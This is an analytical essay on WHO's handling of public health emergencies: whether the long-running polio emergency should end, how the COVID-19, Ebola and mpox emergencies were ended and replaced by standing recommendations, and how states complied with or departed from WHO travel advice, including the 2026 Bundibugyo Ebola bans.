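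The opposing case starts from the definition, which requires an "extraordinary" event. That word is hard to apply to something that has continued in the same two countries for more than twelve years. Defenders might answer that any international spread of a nearly eradicated disease is extraordinary. On that view, though, getting closer to eradication could prolong the emergency.

The polio campaign's targets have also kept moving, so an emergency that lasts until they are met has no predictable end. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fifth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) gives a goal of eradicating wild polio and stopping outbreaks of the main vaccine-derived type by the end of 2023. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) gives 2027 for certifying the end of wild polio and 2029 for the vaccine-derived type. According to WHO's *Statement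 of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the aim is now to interrupt wild transmission in 2026 and stop the vaccine-derived outbreaks by 2028, with certification to follow.

Critics can also argue that a permanent alarm loses its value, which is plausible, though there is little sign of it so far. If the highest alert available until 2025 can mean either a fast-moving Ebola epidemic or the forty-sixth review of an eradication programme, ministers and donors may stop treating it as a reason to act quickly. Several governments reacted to the Bundibugyo declaration within two weeks, and some went further than WHO wanted. This is weak evidence that declarations still prompt action, because governments may have been reacting to the word "Ebola" instead. Any such effect could also be limited to polio, where another three-month extension is no longer much of a warning.

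WHO has a strong case for continuing to advise countries on polio, but less reason to continue the emergency. Standing recommendations do not require a PHEIC, as Nannini and Burci point out, and WHO has used them since 2023. It could therefore end the emergency and still advise countries on vaccination and surveillance. The best remaining objection is that if WHO ended the emergency while cases in Afghanistan were doubling, governments and donors might conclude that the danger had passed. That is a good reason not to end it in 2026, but WHO could have begun preparing the standing recommendations when the committee raised the idea three years earlier.

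## Ending an emergency and moving to standing recommendations

Ending the polio emergency would require a finding that polio no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC, based on the same three criteria that applied at the start. The Regulations contain no other test, such as a number of cases at which an emergency must stop or a minimum period of decline.

The criteria are easy to apply when an outbreak stops completely. In the eastern DRC, health workers had found no new case of Ebola since 27 April 2020, and on 25 June the health ministry declared that the virus had stopped spreading between people. The committee met for less than three hours on 26 June, and Tedros ended the emergency that day, according to WHO's *Final Statement on the 8th meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). Another Ebola outbreak had already begun in Équateur province, but it gave no reason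 to keep the emergency open because genetic sequencing showed that the two were unrelated.

The COVID-19 emergency was harder to end because nobody expected the virus to stop circulating. At its last meeting, on 4 May 2023, the committee cited falling deaths and hospital admissions and high levels of immunity. It accepted that the virus would keep spreading and evolving, but found that COVID-19 was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event" (WHO, 2023). WHO still rated the global risk as high. An event must meet all three criteria to be a PHEIC, so the committee could advise ending the emergency without finding that the virus no longer posed a risk to other countries.

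By this reasoning, a disease can stop being an emergency partly because it has lasted long enough for people to expect it. The polio committee has not reasoned this way, even after twelve years. WHO seems to treat polio as a special case. The National's *Global health exposed as deadly viruses continue to spread, report finds* (2026) cites a WHO estimate that the world has been in a health emergency for about 70 percent of the time since January 2020. The estimate must leave out polio, because including it would raise the figure to 100 percent.

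The COVID-19 figures also show why a simple numerical threshold for ending an emergency would be hard to write. Reported deaths fell from more than 57,000 a week in early 2022 to fewer than 3,000 by the middle of 2023, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The level had been similar in March 2020, when deaths were rising and almost nobody was immune. By mid-2023 deaths were falling and almost everyone had some immunity. The later counts were also less reliable, because many countries had cut back on testing.

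The committee considered the consequences of ending the emergency as well as the three criteria. Before members gave their advice, WHO staff told them that emergency authorizations for vaccines and tests would continue, and that COVAX, a programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, would keep delivering funded doses through 2023. The definition doesn't require this check, but it seems sensible, since critics of an emergency may forget which arrangements depend on it.

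### Advice that outlasts the emergency

Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 and the same day issued seven new temporary recommendations to all states, valid until 4 August. He asked governments to keep reporting deaths and variants, include COVID-19 vaccination in their routine programmes, and continue lifting travel restrictions. When the Ebola emergency ended in 2020, he also issued temporary recommendations that took effect on its last day.

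For COVID-19, the extra three months gave WHO time to prepare a longer-term replacement, which the committee had suggested at its last meeting.

### Standing recommendations and the Review Committee

Standing recommendations replaced the temporary ones. Article 1 defines standing recommendations as non-binding advice on measures "for routine or periodic application" against a specific, continuing public health risk. Article 16 gives WHO the power to issue them, and Article 53 sets out the procedure. The power dates from 2005, but WHO first used it in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox.

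| | Temporary recommendations | Standing recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First issued for | A PHEIC | A continuing health risk, with or without a PHEIC |
| Expert advice from | Emergency Committee | Review Committee |
| Time limit in the Regulations | Three months, renewable | None |
| Role of the World Health Assembly | Renewals must stop by the second Assembly | The next Assembly considers them |

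Either the Director-General or a State Party can propose a standing recommendation. The Director-General must then ask a Review Committee for its views, and any state may submit information to the committee. As with temporary recommendations, the Director-General makes the decision, but must send the committee's views to all states along with the recommendations.

The 20-member COVID-19 Review Committee first met on 27 July 2023, in a closed session and an open one with governments and international organizations. It met again on 2 August and approved its report on 4 August, eight days after it first met and the day the temporary recommendations expired. WHO staff had drafted the standing recommendations before the first session.

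Members disagreed about whether COVID-19 needed standing recommendations. Some worried that they would distract governments from other diseases when COVID-19 was doing less harm, or thought that ordinary technical advice would be enough. Under Article 53, the procedure begins when the Director-General considers a standing recommendation "necessary and appropriate". Most members thought that standing recommendations for COVID-19 met that standard, but the whole committee could agree only on the much weaker claim that they "may prove useful".

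They also disagreed about how much the recommendations could cover. Some thought WHO should recommend only measures that directly reduce international spread, such as those listed in Article 18. Others favored a broader scope, arguing that anything that controls a disease inside a country also helps stop it from crossing borders. The committee did not settle the question and left two proposals, on clinical care and on fair access to vaccines and medicines, to the Director-General's discretion.

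The narrow view is closer to the text, but it would have excluded much of the advice WHO had already given in temporary recommendations. It would also have left little to recommend for COVID-19 in 2023, when WHO's main advice directly about travel was that governments should lift their remaining restrictions and not impose new ones unilaterally.

Tedros issued standing recommendations slightly late for both diseases. Those for COVID-19 came on 9 August, five days after the temporary recommendations expired. According to Nannini and Burci, the gap for mpox was about ten days.

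### End dates that the rules do not require

Tedros gave both sets of standing recommendations an end date, although the Regulations did not require one. The COVID-19 Review Committee had advised a defined period and suggested an end date of 30 April 2025, which matched the end of WHO's two-year plan for the disease. It also suggested a review in mid-2024.

| | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 9 August 2023 | 21 August 2023 |
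| Original end date | 30 April 2025 | 20 August 2024 |
| First extension, to | 30 April 2026 | 20 August 2025 |
| Second extension, to | – | 20 August 2026 |
| Third extension, to | – | August 2027 |

allAfrica's *11 African Countries Record 1,153 Mpox Cases in Six Weeks* (2026) gives the latest end date for the mpox recommendations, which were therefore still in force in December 2026. The COVID-19 recommendations lapsed on 30 April 2026, the end date in WHO's extension, unless Tedros extended them again.

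A voluntary end date has some value, because someone at WHO has to decide whether to continue. But that decision gets less scrutiny than the renewal of temporary recommendations. An Emergency Committee normally meets before each of those renewals, and WHO publishes a report of its discussion. WHO's *Extension of the Standing Recommendations for mpox* (2025) still cites the 2023 Review Committee for its expert advice, and it justifies another year with a single sentence about the global situation and a link to WHO's case data.

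The Assembly's role has also shrunk. WHO submitted the original mpox recommendations for the Assembly's "consideration", the word used in Article 53, but presented the first extension "for information" and planned to do the same with the second. The drafters set no time limit, so they had no reason to write a procedure for extensions, and WHO can reasonably argue that it has followed the rules. But governments now have less oversight of the third year of this advice than they had of the first, and it would make more sense for them to have at least as much.

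### Whether WHO ended the first mpox emergency too soon

Tedros ended the first mpox emergency in May 2023 and declared a second on 14 August 2024. The two emergencies had different causes, so the second doesn't show that ending the first was a mistake. The 2022 outbreak, mostly in Europe and the Americas, came from a strain called clade II. The 2024 declaration followed a surge in the DRC and the spread of a new strain, clade Ib, to neighbouring countries, according to Nairametrics' *WHO says Africa accounts for 75% of mpox cases* (2026).

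A PHEIC concerns a particular event, and by May 2023 the event Tedros had declared in 2022 was largely over. CIDRAP's *WHO extends mpox emergency as more transmissible clade 1a variant identified* describes clade Ib as novel at the time of the 2024 declaration. It would be unfair to blame committee members for not foreseeing it in May 2023, when they would have had little or no evidence about it.

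Critics can answer that mpox in Central Africa was a known danger. McNab, Torreele and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mpox* that years of neglect had led to a more dangerous virus that was now crossing borders. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which was set up to examine the response to COVID-19, reached a similar conclusion in an October 2026 report on mpox. The National reports that the panel blamed a lack of preparedness and of investment in communities. The two criticisms are not fully independent, because the panel's co-chairs, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, are among McNab's co-authors.

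If the emergency had continued, the committee would also have kept meeting about every three months, and members might have heard about the new strain and asked for action before August 2024. This is the best argument that ending the emergency was a mistake.

However, the neglect had begun long before 2023 and continued while the emergency was open. Sania Nishtar, the head of the vaccine alliance Gavi, says in WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) that lower-income countries were "left behind" in access to vaccines during the 2022 outbreak. The emergency had not brought them vaccines in its first nine months, so it is not obvious that keeping it open for another fifteen would have done so. The second emergency did better, because WHO and its partners set up a system for sharing vaccines in 2024, but The National reports that the campaign still fell far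 short of its target of vaccinating 6.4 million people in Africa.

Ending the first emergency was therefore probably right under the definition. The failure came afterwards. In the standing recommendations, WHO asked governments to build capacity in poorer places where mpox was still spreading, make vaccines available to people at risk, and study how the virus spread in West, Central and East Africa. This was good advice about the right problem, but governments didn't have to follow it and many couldn't afford to.

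### The second mpox ending

Tedros ended the second emergency on 5 September 2025. International SOS's *WHO ends Public Health Emergency of International Concern for mpox* (2025) attributes the decision to a sustained fall in cases and deaths in several African countries and to a better understanding of how mpox spread and who became severely ill.

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention disagreed about the timing and kept its separate continental emergency open until January 2026. SSHAP's *African concerns are global concerns*, an account of a symposium in Kinshasa, uses the difference to ask whose priorities decide what counts as a global concern. The question is fair because a disease can remain serious in one region after it has become a small problem elsewhere, though in this case the two bodies differed by only about four months.

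The virus has continued to spread since then. Madagascar has had the world's largest outbreak since December 2025, with 3,436 confirmed cases and 22 deaths by mid-August 2026. Nine European countries have reported that clade Ib is spreading in their communities. Thirteen countries in the Americas reported 3,269 cases and four deaths between January and November 2026, and cases had been rising since late September, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *PAHO urges heightened surveillance as mpox cases rise in the Americas* (2026).

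These figures show that international spread, one of the three criteria, continued. They are weaker evidence that the event was still extraordinary. In July 2026, countries worldwide reported 1,370 confirmed cases and seven deaths, and WHO rated the global risk as moderate. But WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox, external situation report 67* (2026) warns that surveillance is declining, so the true numbers are probably higher. Mpox also remains a "graded emergency", a classification that WHO uses to organize its own response and that doesn't depend on a PHEIC. The second ending looks reasonable so far, though a large rise in deaths would change that.

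### Whether a lasting replacement makes an ending safer

WHO ended the Zika emergency in November 2016, before it had ever issued a standing recommendation, and moved the work into a long-term programme. Critics feared that governments and donors would lose interest, and objected that Brazil's mosquito season was about to begin. But by then researchers had established that Zika caused microcephaly, and affected children would need years of care, which an emergency declaration was poorly suited to provide.

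These cases suggest that a fixed-term measure can lapse with less risk if a lasting arrangement is ready to replace it, though the last five endings only partly support this.

| Emergency ended | Replacement | New emergency over the same disease? |
|---|---|---|
| Zika, 2016 | Long-term WHO programme | No |
| Ebola in eastern DRC, 2020 | 90-day national plan, short of money and staff | Yes, in 2026, from a different virus |
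| COVID-19, 2023 | Two-year plan, then standing recommendations | No |
| Mpox, 2023 | Standing recommendations, but no shared vaccine supply | Yes, after 15 months |
| Mpox, 2025 | Standing recommendations already in force | No, as of December 2026 |

The end of the first mpox emergency counts against the rule if any formal replacement is enough, since mpox had standing recommendations and still became an emergency again. The rule fits mpox better if the replacement must also have funding and supplies. Mpox had no permanent global vaccine stockpile until August 2026, more than three years after the first emergency ended. The Ebola plan was also short of resources, but Bundibugyo virus caused the 2026 epidemic, so the epidemic is weak evidence of whether that plan failed.

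The diseases may explain the results better than the replacements do. Ebola had stopped spreading in eastern DRC when the emergency ended, and most people had some immunity to COVID-19. Both endings might have gone as well without a replacement. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

There is better evidence that having a replacement makes it easier to end an emergency. Before the COVID-19 committee advised ending that emergency, it asked WHO to explain how standing recommendations worked and what would happen to vaccine authorizations. In 2025, Tedros extended the mpox standing recommendations 16 days before he ended the emergency, so the committee could advise ending it and countries would still have guidance. But having a replacement available doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as the continuing polio emergency shows.

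## What states did with the recommendations

WHO's recommendations can only affect an outbreak if governments follow them. A government can depart from the advice in three ways:

- doing more than WHO advises, such as closing a border;
- doing less, such as letting the contacts of patients travel;
- failing to report a measure to WHO.

Governments depart from WHO's recommendations either by taking measures it advises against, which usually include travel bans, or by doing less than it recommends, for example on vaccination or contact tracing. Travel bans are the easiest departure to count because governments announce them and travellers notice them, while a government that traces too few contacts has no reason to announce it. The number of travel bans is therefore a poor measure of how well states follow the recommendations as a whole.

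### Entry bans during the West African Ebola epidemic

In August 2014, WHO asked the countries with Ebola to screen departing travellers at every international airport, seaport and land crossing, and to stop patients and their contacts from travelling. It did not advise a general travel ban, and it wanted other countries not to impose one.

In *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) counted the states that went further than the recommendations. Between 9 March and 8 April 2015, they searched the web for the entry rules of all 196 states then bound by the Regulations. They looked for government websites first, then travel and news websites if they found none. When the information was missing or contradictory, they emailed an embassy. They obtained usable data for 187 states.

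| Rule for foreigners arriving from countries with widespread Ebola | States | Share of 187 |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 43 | 23.0% |
| Entry only with a medical certificate | 8 | 4.3% |
| Compulsory quarantine | 6 | 3.2% |
| No entry for citizens of the affected countries | 1 | 0.5% |
| Total | 58 | 31.0% |

By this count, almost a third of states did more than WHO advised. WHO had not recommended screening people on arrival either, though it asked countries that did so to share what they learned. Of the 144 states that let these travellers in, 85 screened them. If arrival screening also counts as doing more than WHO advised, the total rises to at least 128 of the 187 states, or 68 percent.

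Rhymer and Speare did not count screening as a departure from the recommendations, and they give France, which took the temperature of passengers on direct flights, as an example of full adoption. Their narrower definition is more useful, because a temperature check delays a traveller by minutes while an entry ban keeps them out.

Bans were most common in the Americas, where 15 of 35 states had one, including nine Caribbean island states. In WHO's African region, 18 of 47 states had a ban, while in its European region Romania was the only one of 53. Bans varied less by income than by region. About 18 percent of high-income countries had one, compared with 17 percent of low-income countries and 32 percent of lower-middle-income countries.

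Governments did not always call their measures bans. In October 2014, Australia stopped assessing visa applications from citizens of the affected countries, and it later extended its restrictions to almost all foreigners who had recently been in those countries. The government said this was not a travel ban. Rhymer and Speare counted it as one, which seems right, because most of these travellers could not enter.

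Some of the other measures offered little protection. From February 2015, Afghanistan required visa applicants to have a recent doctor's certificate that they were free of Ebola. But people can carry the virus for up to 21 days before they fall ill, and a test may not detect it until the third day of symptoms. A doctor could therefore have certified an infected traveller in good faith.

The count could be too high or too low. The main source for 16 of the 43 bans was a travel or news website. If all 16 were mistakes, the number of bans would fall to 27, or 14 percent of states. But the search began seven months after WHO declared the emergency, so it would have missed any ban that a government had already lifted. The number of states that banned travellers at some point was probably higher than 43.

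Rhymer and Speare also say that the bans conflicted with the Regulations. This goes too far, because the recommendations were non-binding and Article 43 allows stricter measures that a state can justify. Their figures show how many states exceeded WHO's advice, but doing so did not necessarily breach the Regulations. The figures also cover only how states treated arriving travellers. They don't show whether Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone screened everyone who left, as WHO had asked, or whether the 58 states reported their measures to WHO.

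### H1N1, COVID-19 and polio

Rhymer and Speare believed their study was the first attempt to measure how far states followed the 2005 Regulations in an emergency, although WHO had already declared emergencies over H1N1 and polio.

In 2009, WHO advised governments not to close their borders over H1N1. Several Latin American countries suspended flights from Mexico anyway. China, Russia and other countries went beyond WHO's advice by banning pork from Mexico and parts of the United States, although the virus was spreading from person to person and people do not catch influenza from properly cooked pork.

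The COVID-19 committee also asked states for restraint, saying on 30 January 2020 that it did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade. The United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, and by April most countries had closed their borders to at least some foreigners. The early bans clearly went beyond the advice, but the later ones are harder to classify because WHO came to accept travel measures proportionate to the risk. WHO was still asking governments to lift some of the restrictions when it ended the emergency in May 2023.

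WHO's polio recommendations are addressed to affected states, which bear the cost of following them. A state from which the virus could spread abroad should ensure that residents and long-term visitors are vaccinated before they travel and give them a vaccination certificate. A state that lets them leave unvaccinated does less than WHO advised.

Pakistan introduced a vaccination requirement for departing travellers in June 2014, about a month after WHO declared the emergency. This shows that the government accepted the advice, but not how many travellers received a dose, particularly at the land crossings into Afghanistan. Other governments can also demand the certificate on arrival, which gives travellers a reason to get vaccinated even if their own government enforces the rule badly, so it is hard to tell how much vaccination resulted from the affected state's compliance.

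### The first bans of 2026

Countries responded to the Bundibugyo epidemic with a new round of travel bans, although WHO had advised against them from the first day. WHO's advice of 17 May, reproduced in PAHO (2026), was that "no country should close its borders or impose restrictions on travel or trade." WHO described such measures as usually the result of fear, with no basis in science. It worded its formal recommendations of 22 May more mildly.

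The United States acted between those two dates. Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reports that on 18 May, the day after the emergency declaration, the acting head of the CDC signed an order barring entry to foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. The order exempted American citizens and permanent residents (green card holders), but on 22 May the CDC extended the ban to permanent residents.

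The governments that acted first did so before WHO had issued its temporary recommendations, so the advice they disregarded was only provisional. This makes little practical difference, because the provisional advice was clearer than the recommendations.

Other governments soon followed. The table combines a tally of entry rules from AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026) with two versions of a Reuters list, both titled *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, from MyJoyOnline and the Sunday Times (2026). The entry for the United Arab Emirates comes from Dada's *United States Extends Travel Ban To 3 African Countries* (2026).

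| State | Start | Who could not enter | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 May | Foreigners in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the last 21 days | 30 days |
| Bahrain | 19 May | Foreigners in the same three countries in the last 30 days | 30 days |
| Jordan | 20 May | Everyone arriving from the DRC or Uganda, except Jordanians | 30 days |
| Rwanda | By 25 May | Foreigners in the DRC in the last 30 days | – |
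| Bahamas | 26 May | Residents of the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan | 30 days |
| Canada | 27 May | Residents of the same three countries | 90 days |
| Uganda | 27 May | Most people crossing from the DRC | 4 weeks |
| United Arab Emirates | 6 June | Anyone travelling from the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, even through a third country | – |

Thailand let travellers from the DRC and Uganda enter through one airport but quarantined them for at least 21 days. Under the definition that Rhymer and Speare used for the earlier epidemic, at least nine states therefore did more than WHO advised in the first three weeks. This does not show an improvement on the 58 states of 2015, because the nine come from journalists' lists of measures they had heard of, whereas Rhymer and Speare looked up the rules of every state.

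Canada, Bahrain and Rwanda are on both lists of entry bans. The United States was not among the 58 states in 2015 but was one of the first to act in 2026.

Some of the details are hard to justify on medical grounds. Bahrain and Rwanda both looked back 30 days, although WHO asked countries to monitor contacts for only 21 days. The United States, Canada, Bahrain, the Bahamas and the United Arab Emirates included South Sudan, which had reported no cases. They had some reason to worry, because South Sudan has a long border with the DRC and Uganda, and a poor country at war might miss its first cases. The same argument would apply to several other neighbours they left out.

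The US order applied to foreigners of any nationality who had been in the three countries. A Ugandan who had spent the past month in London, for example, could still enter. In Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), the legal researcher Reza Khabook criticizes the order as a ban based on nationality, which is mostly wrong. His criticism fits Canada better, since Canada suspended the immigration documents of people from the three countries.

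### Governments that did not follow

The European Union, by contrast, did as WHO asked. On 22 May its Health Security Committee, which coordinates member governments' health policies, said that even screening arrivals from the DRC and Uganda was unnecessary because the risk to people in Europe was low.

Other governments chose milder measures than a ban. Kenya, India and Zambia screened travellers, and Singapore used health declarations. Mexico asked people arriving from the DRC to quarantine. Most of these measures were close to WHO's advice that distant countries be ready to detect and treat travellers with an unexplained fever.

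Other countries' restrictions still affected European airlines. KLM cancelled flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries would no longer admit people who had recently been there, including KLM's crews. Brussels Airlines kept flying but, according to the Sunday Times, had to change its rosters so that crew who had been to Uganda or the DRC were not sent to the United States. WHO had asked governments to work with airlines to keep them from going beyond its advice. But the Dutch government could hardly have persuaded KLM to strand its crews, so KLM's flights stopped even though no European government had ordered it.

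### Rwanda and Uganda

The two neighbours of the DRC had more reason to worry than Canada or Bahrain. WHO rated the risk to countries bordering the affected states as high, and people cross these borders every day to trade, work and see doctors. WHO still asked Rwanda not to refuse entry, and wanted better surveillance at the crossings instead. Rwanda kept out foreigners who had been in the DRC, but let its own citizens and permanent residents return and quarantined them.

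Uganda is a less clear case. WHO's formal recommendations grouped it with the DRC, and the advice to that group did not mention refusing entry. When Uganda closed the border, it therefore went beyond those recommendations without contradicting them, but it did contradict the general advice of 17 May.

Uganda tightened its border measures in stages. By 25 May, the government had suspended flights to and from the DRC and public ferries on the Semliki River, which forms part of the border. On 27 May it closed the border for four weeks, with exceptions for Ebola responders, aid and security operations, food and cargo. Anyone else with permission to enter had to isolate for 21 days.

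Uganda was thus restricting travellers from the DRC while complaining about other countries' restrictions on Ugandans. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because the DRC had a large and growing epidemic just across the border and Uganda exempted essential traffic. The United States and Canada were restricting people from a distant country with only a few cases.

### Appeals from WHO

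On 30 May, Tedros visited Bunia, the capital of Ituri, and urged governments to reconsider their travel restrictions and border closures. He said the restrictions could discourage countries from reporting cases openly (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). By then, the DRC and Uganda had at least 134 confirmed cases between them.

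He repeated the appeal in Kampala on 8 June. The United States renewed its order 13 days later. According to UA.News' *US extends restrictions on entry for travelers from Uganda*, Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, said in August that he had also asked Washington to lift its bans on African countries. The US order stayed in force.

By October, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, was saying that travel restrictions had "no scientific backing" as a way to control outbreaks (Sekyi, 2026, *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*). The evidence Khabook summarizes is more mixed. Studies of past outbreaks suggest that restrictions delay the spread of a disease rather than prevent it, and that the benefit fades with time.

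A delay could still help a government that needed a few weeks to prepare. The stated purpose of the US order was to give officials "the time necessary to conduct a full assessment" of the risks, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for the first 30 days, but it gets weaker with each renewal. When the CDC renewed the order in October, almost five months after the first one, Dada reported that the risk assessment was still under way.

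### What the August and November renewals changed

WHO renewed its recommendations on 24 August and 25 November. If governments were following them closely, some national measures should have changed soon afterwards.

The August renewal was the better test because Uganda had left WHO's highest-risk group and its outbreak was about to end. The CDC still kept Uganda in the order when renewing it on 11 September, 11 October and 10 November.

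The CDC gave a reason in October. It accepted that Uganda had contained its own outbreak, but said that people travelling overland from the DRC could bring the virus back, especially to health workers and the western districts where Congolese patients go for treatment. It cited a man who had travelled from the DRC to Uganda, flown from Kampala to Nairobi on 2 October and died of the disease on 5 October.

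The order already barred people who had been in the DRC, whatever route they took, so including Uganda made sense only if the virus might be spreading there unnoticed. The order did not include Kenya, which had just confirmed a case.

Canada also kept its restrictions. Its first 90 days ended in late August, so it must have extended them around the time of WHO's first renewal. It extended them again in late November, until 25 February 2027, according to HeadTopics' *Canada extends Ebola travel restrictions for 90 days* (2026), a rewritten Canadian Press story. The previous term was due to end on 27 November, the day WHO announced its third set of recommendations.

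Canada's rules had changed by then. In May, foreigners who had been in the DRC but did not live in one of the three countries could enter and quarantine. By November, according to HeadTopics, no foreigner who had been in the DRC in the last 21 days could board a flight to Canada, while those who had been in Uganda or South Sudan could still enter if they quarantined. Canada had become stricter towards the country where the epidemic was growing, so its rules followed the disease more closely than they followed WHO, which still did not recommend a general ban.

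Khabook reports that Canada originally linked its measures to the football World Cup, which it was hosting with the United States and Mexico. The tournament ended in July, and Canada has since extended the measures at least twice, for the broader reason that they reduce the risk of Ebola entering and spreading.

Uganda next changed its rules in October, when it banned transit by people who had been in the DRC. It was again responding to new cases rather than to a renewal. Along with the ban, it required a form from every traveller so that officials could trace contacts, and it threatened to prosecute anyone who entered by an unauthorized route, Xinhua reports.

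The stronger checks on travellers that WHO recommended in November brought its advice slightly closer to what many governments were already doing.

The following measures were in place at the start of December 2026:

- The US order of 10 November ran until 10 December. According to Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026), a separate rule that allows such orders to cover permanent residents had been extended to 25 May 2027, but that rule does not bar anyone by itself.
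- Canada's restrictions ran until 25 February 2027.
- Uganda had barred transit by travellers from the DRC since October.

The original 30-day bans in Bahrain, Jordan and the Bahamas would have ended in June unless those governments renewed them.

US and Canadian officials reviewed their measures on their own timetables rather than WHO's. The US government kept its ban at all six renewals between June and November.

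### Doing less than WHO asked

The advice to the DRC was mainly to act, so compliance there depends on how much of the work got done. WHO had asked the authorities to monitor each contact of a patient for 21 days. Sekyi reports that contact tracing coverage fell from 87 percent in September to 80 percent by 5 October. The CDC considered 95 percent necessary to control transmission.

This is less than WHO asked for, but calling it disobedience would be misleading. WHO verified at least 94 attacks on health workers, patients and health facilities in the DRC over six months, and a team that can't safely reach a village will miss contacts there even if the government supports the recommendations. WHO had also accepted in May that officials might have to prioritize the contacts at highest risk.

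The case of the man who died in Kenya shows how hard it is to identify non-compliance. He died three days after his flight, so he was probably already ill when he travelled. Officials at the land border or the airport may not have screened him, or they may have screened him properly and missed the signs, perhaps because he had taken something for his fever. Only a failure to screen him would have fallen short of WHO's advice, but outsiders can't tell which happened.

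WHO also asked distant states, including rich ones, to prepare to help evacuate and bring home citizens who had been exposed. The United States evacuated one American with symptoms to Germany. According to Völkerrechtsblog, it also negotiated a quarantine centre on a Kenyan military base, for Americans only and with no role for Kenyan health officials, but Kenya's High Court suspended the plan. The plan is a weak example of a state doing less than WHO asked. Keeping exposed citizens in Kenya is not the same as bringing them home, but WHO had asked only for preparation, and a quarantine centre near the outbreak might have been part of an evacuation plan.

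### Reporting to WHO

Failure to report is the hardest departure to detect, because a public announcement doesn't show whether a government also informed WHO within the 48 hours that Article 43 allows. The CDC published its order and the health reasons for it, which is much of what WHO would need, but it could have done so without sending WHO anything. Another government might have reported promptly and said little in public. The press lists therefore can't show which of the nine states met the deadline.

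Besides receiving the reports, WHO monitors such measures itself and verifies them where necessary, according to its *IHR Travel & Trade Measures*. This suggests that it doesn't expect every government to report, though it might want to check even if reporting were perfect.

### What states would have done without the advice

None of these figures show how much difference the recommendations made. Suppose 43 states banned travellers in 2015. If 80 would have done so without WHO's advice, the recommendations were a considerable success. If 43 would have done so anyway, they achieved nothing on this point. Rhymer and Speare would have found the same 43 bans in either case.

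Compliance is just as hard to interpret. The EU cited the low risk to its population as the reason for its decision, which would have been a good reason even without WHO's advice. But WHO published the same risk assessment that day, which may have made the decision easier to defend. The DRC had fought many Ebola outbreaks before 2026 and would have traced contacts without a recommendation.

The recommendations' successes also mostly go unrecorded, because a government that considers a ban and drops it on WHO's advice has nothing to announce. The appeals of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that WHO has no influence. They show that it failed to change the minds of governments that had already acted, and these were probably the hardest to persuade.

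The emergency declaration may also have encouraged the bans that the recommendations were supposed to prevent. The first US order came one day after the declaration, but governments may have been reacting to the outbreak itself.

The evidence from research on COVID-19 is somewhat better. According to Völkerrechtsblog, governments routinely cited the emergency declaration in decrees imposing restrictions, and courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful. The declaration gave ministers a legal argument for acting, though a government may cite a declaration to justify something it had already decided to do. Ministers could also use this argument without following the advice that WHO issued at the same time.

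## Why states depart from the recommendations, and the consequences

Governments that depart from WHO's advice usually know what it is. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, a senior official in Oman's health ministry, told a government committee on civil aviation that WHO did not recommend travel or trade restrictions over COVID-19. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. According to *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020), he then told his contacts at WHO that such decisions were up to national governments.

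Ministers may make decisions like Oman's because they want to reassure the public, doubt that their hospitals could cope, are copying other governments, expect no punishment, or think that WHO is wrong.

### Bans as political cover

The political scientist Catherine Worsnop has done much of the statistical work on this question. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016), she argues that a ban gives a government "political cover". If the disease arrives anyway, ministers can point to the ban as proof that they tried to keep it out. Governments value this cover most when they depend on votes and doubt that their health services could contain an outbreak. Weak health systems therefore matter mainly through politics. They could hardly explain a ban by themselves, because a government doesn't need laboratories or trained staff to leave a border open.

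Worsnop tested the argument on the H1N1 pandemic. On 26 April 2009, WHO advised against trade and travel restrictions. Worsnop recorded which of WHO's 193 member states had such a restriction in place on or after 27 April, and how quickly each had imposed it. She relied mainly on WHO's situation reports and a World Trade Organization (WTO) database, and found restrictions in 47 states.

She classed a health system as strong if the country could already diagnose type A influenza, which 86 states could. She measured democracy with the Polity score, a standard scale from −10 to 10. She used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant.

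Among states with a democracy score of 7, those with weak health systems were 28 percentage points more likely to impose a restriction. The model estimated a 38 percent chance for El Salvador and a 10 percent chance for Colombia, an equally democratic country with better laboratories. The states with weak health systems were also about five times as likely to act on any given day. Worsnop takes this speed as evidence that governments were anticipating public anger, since the public had little time to demand anything. Among states with a score below 4, health system quality made no significant difference to whether they imposed restrictions.

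She tested several rival explanations on the same data.

| Explanation | What Worsnop measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of US retaliation | Dependence on US trade and aid | No deterrent effect |
| Imitation | Share of other states in the region with restrictions the day before | No significant effect |
| Nearby infection | Share of other states in the region with cases the day before | No significant effect |
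| Respect for law | An index of the rule of law at home | Fewer restrictions |
| Protection of farmers | Domestic livestock production | No relationship |

Jordan is her clearest example of political cover. In May 2009, it publicly banned fresh pork from the United States, but the ban stopped no imports, because the small amount of American pork Jordan had bought the previous year was all frozen or heat-treated. An agriculture official called the ban a precaution taken because of public pressure and fear.

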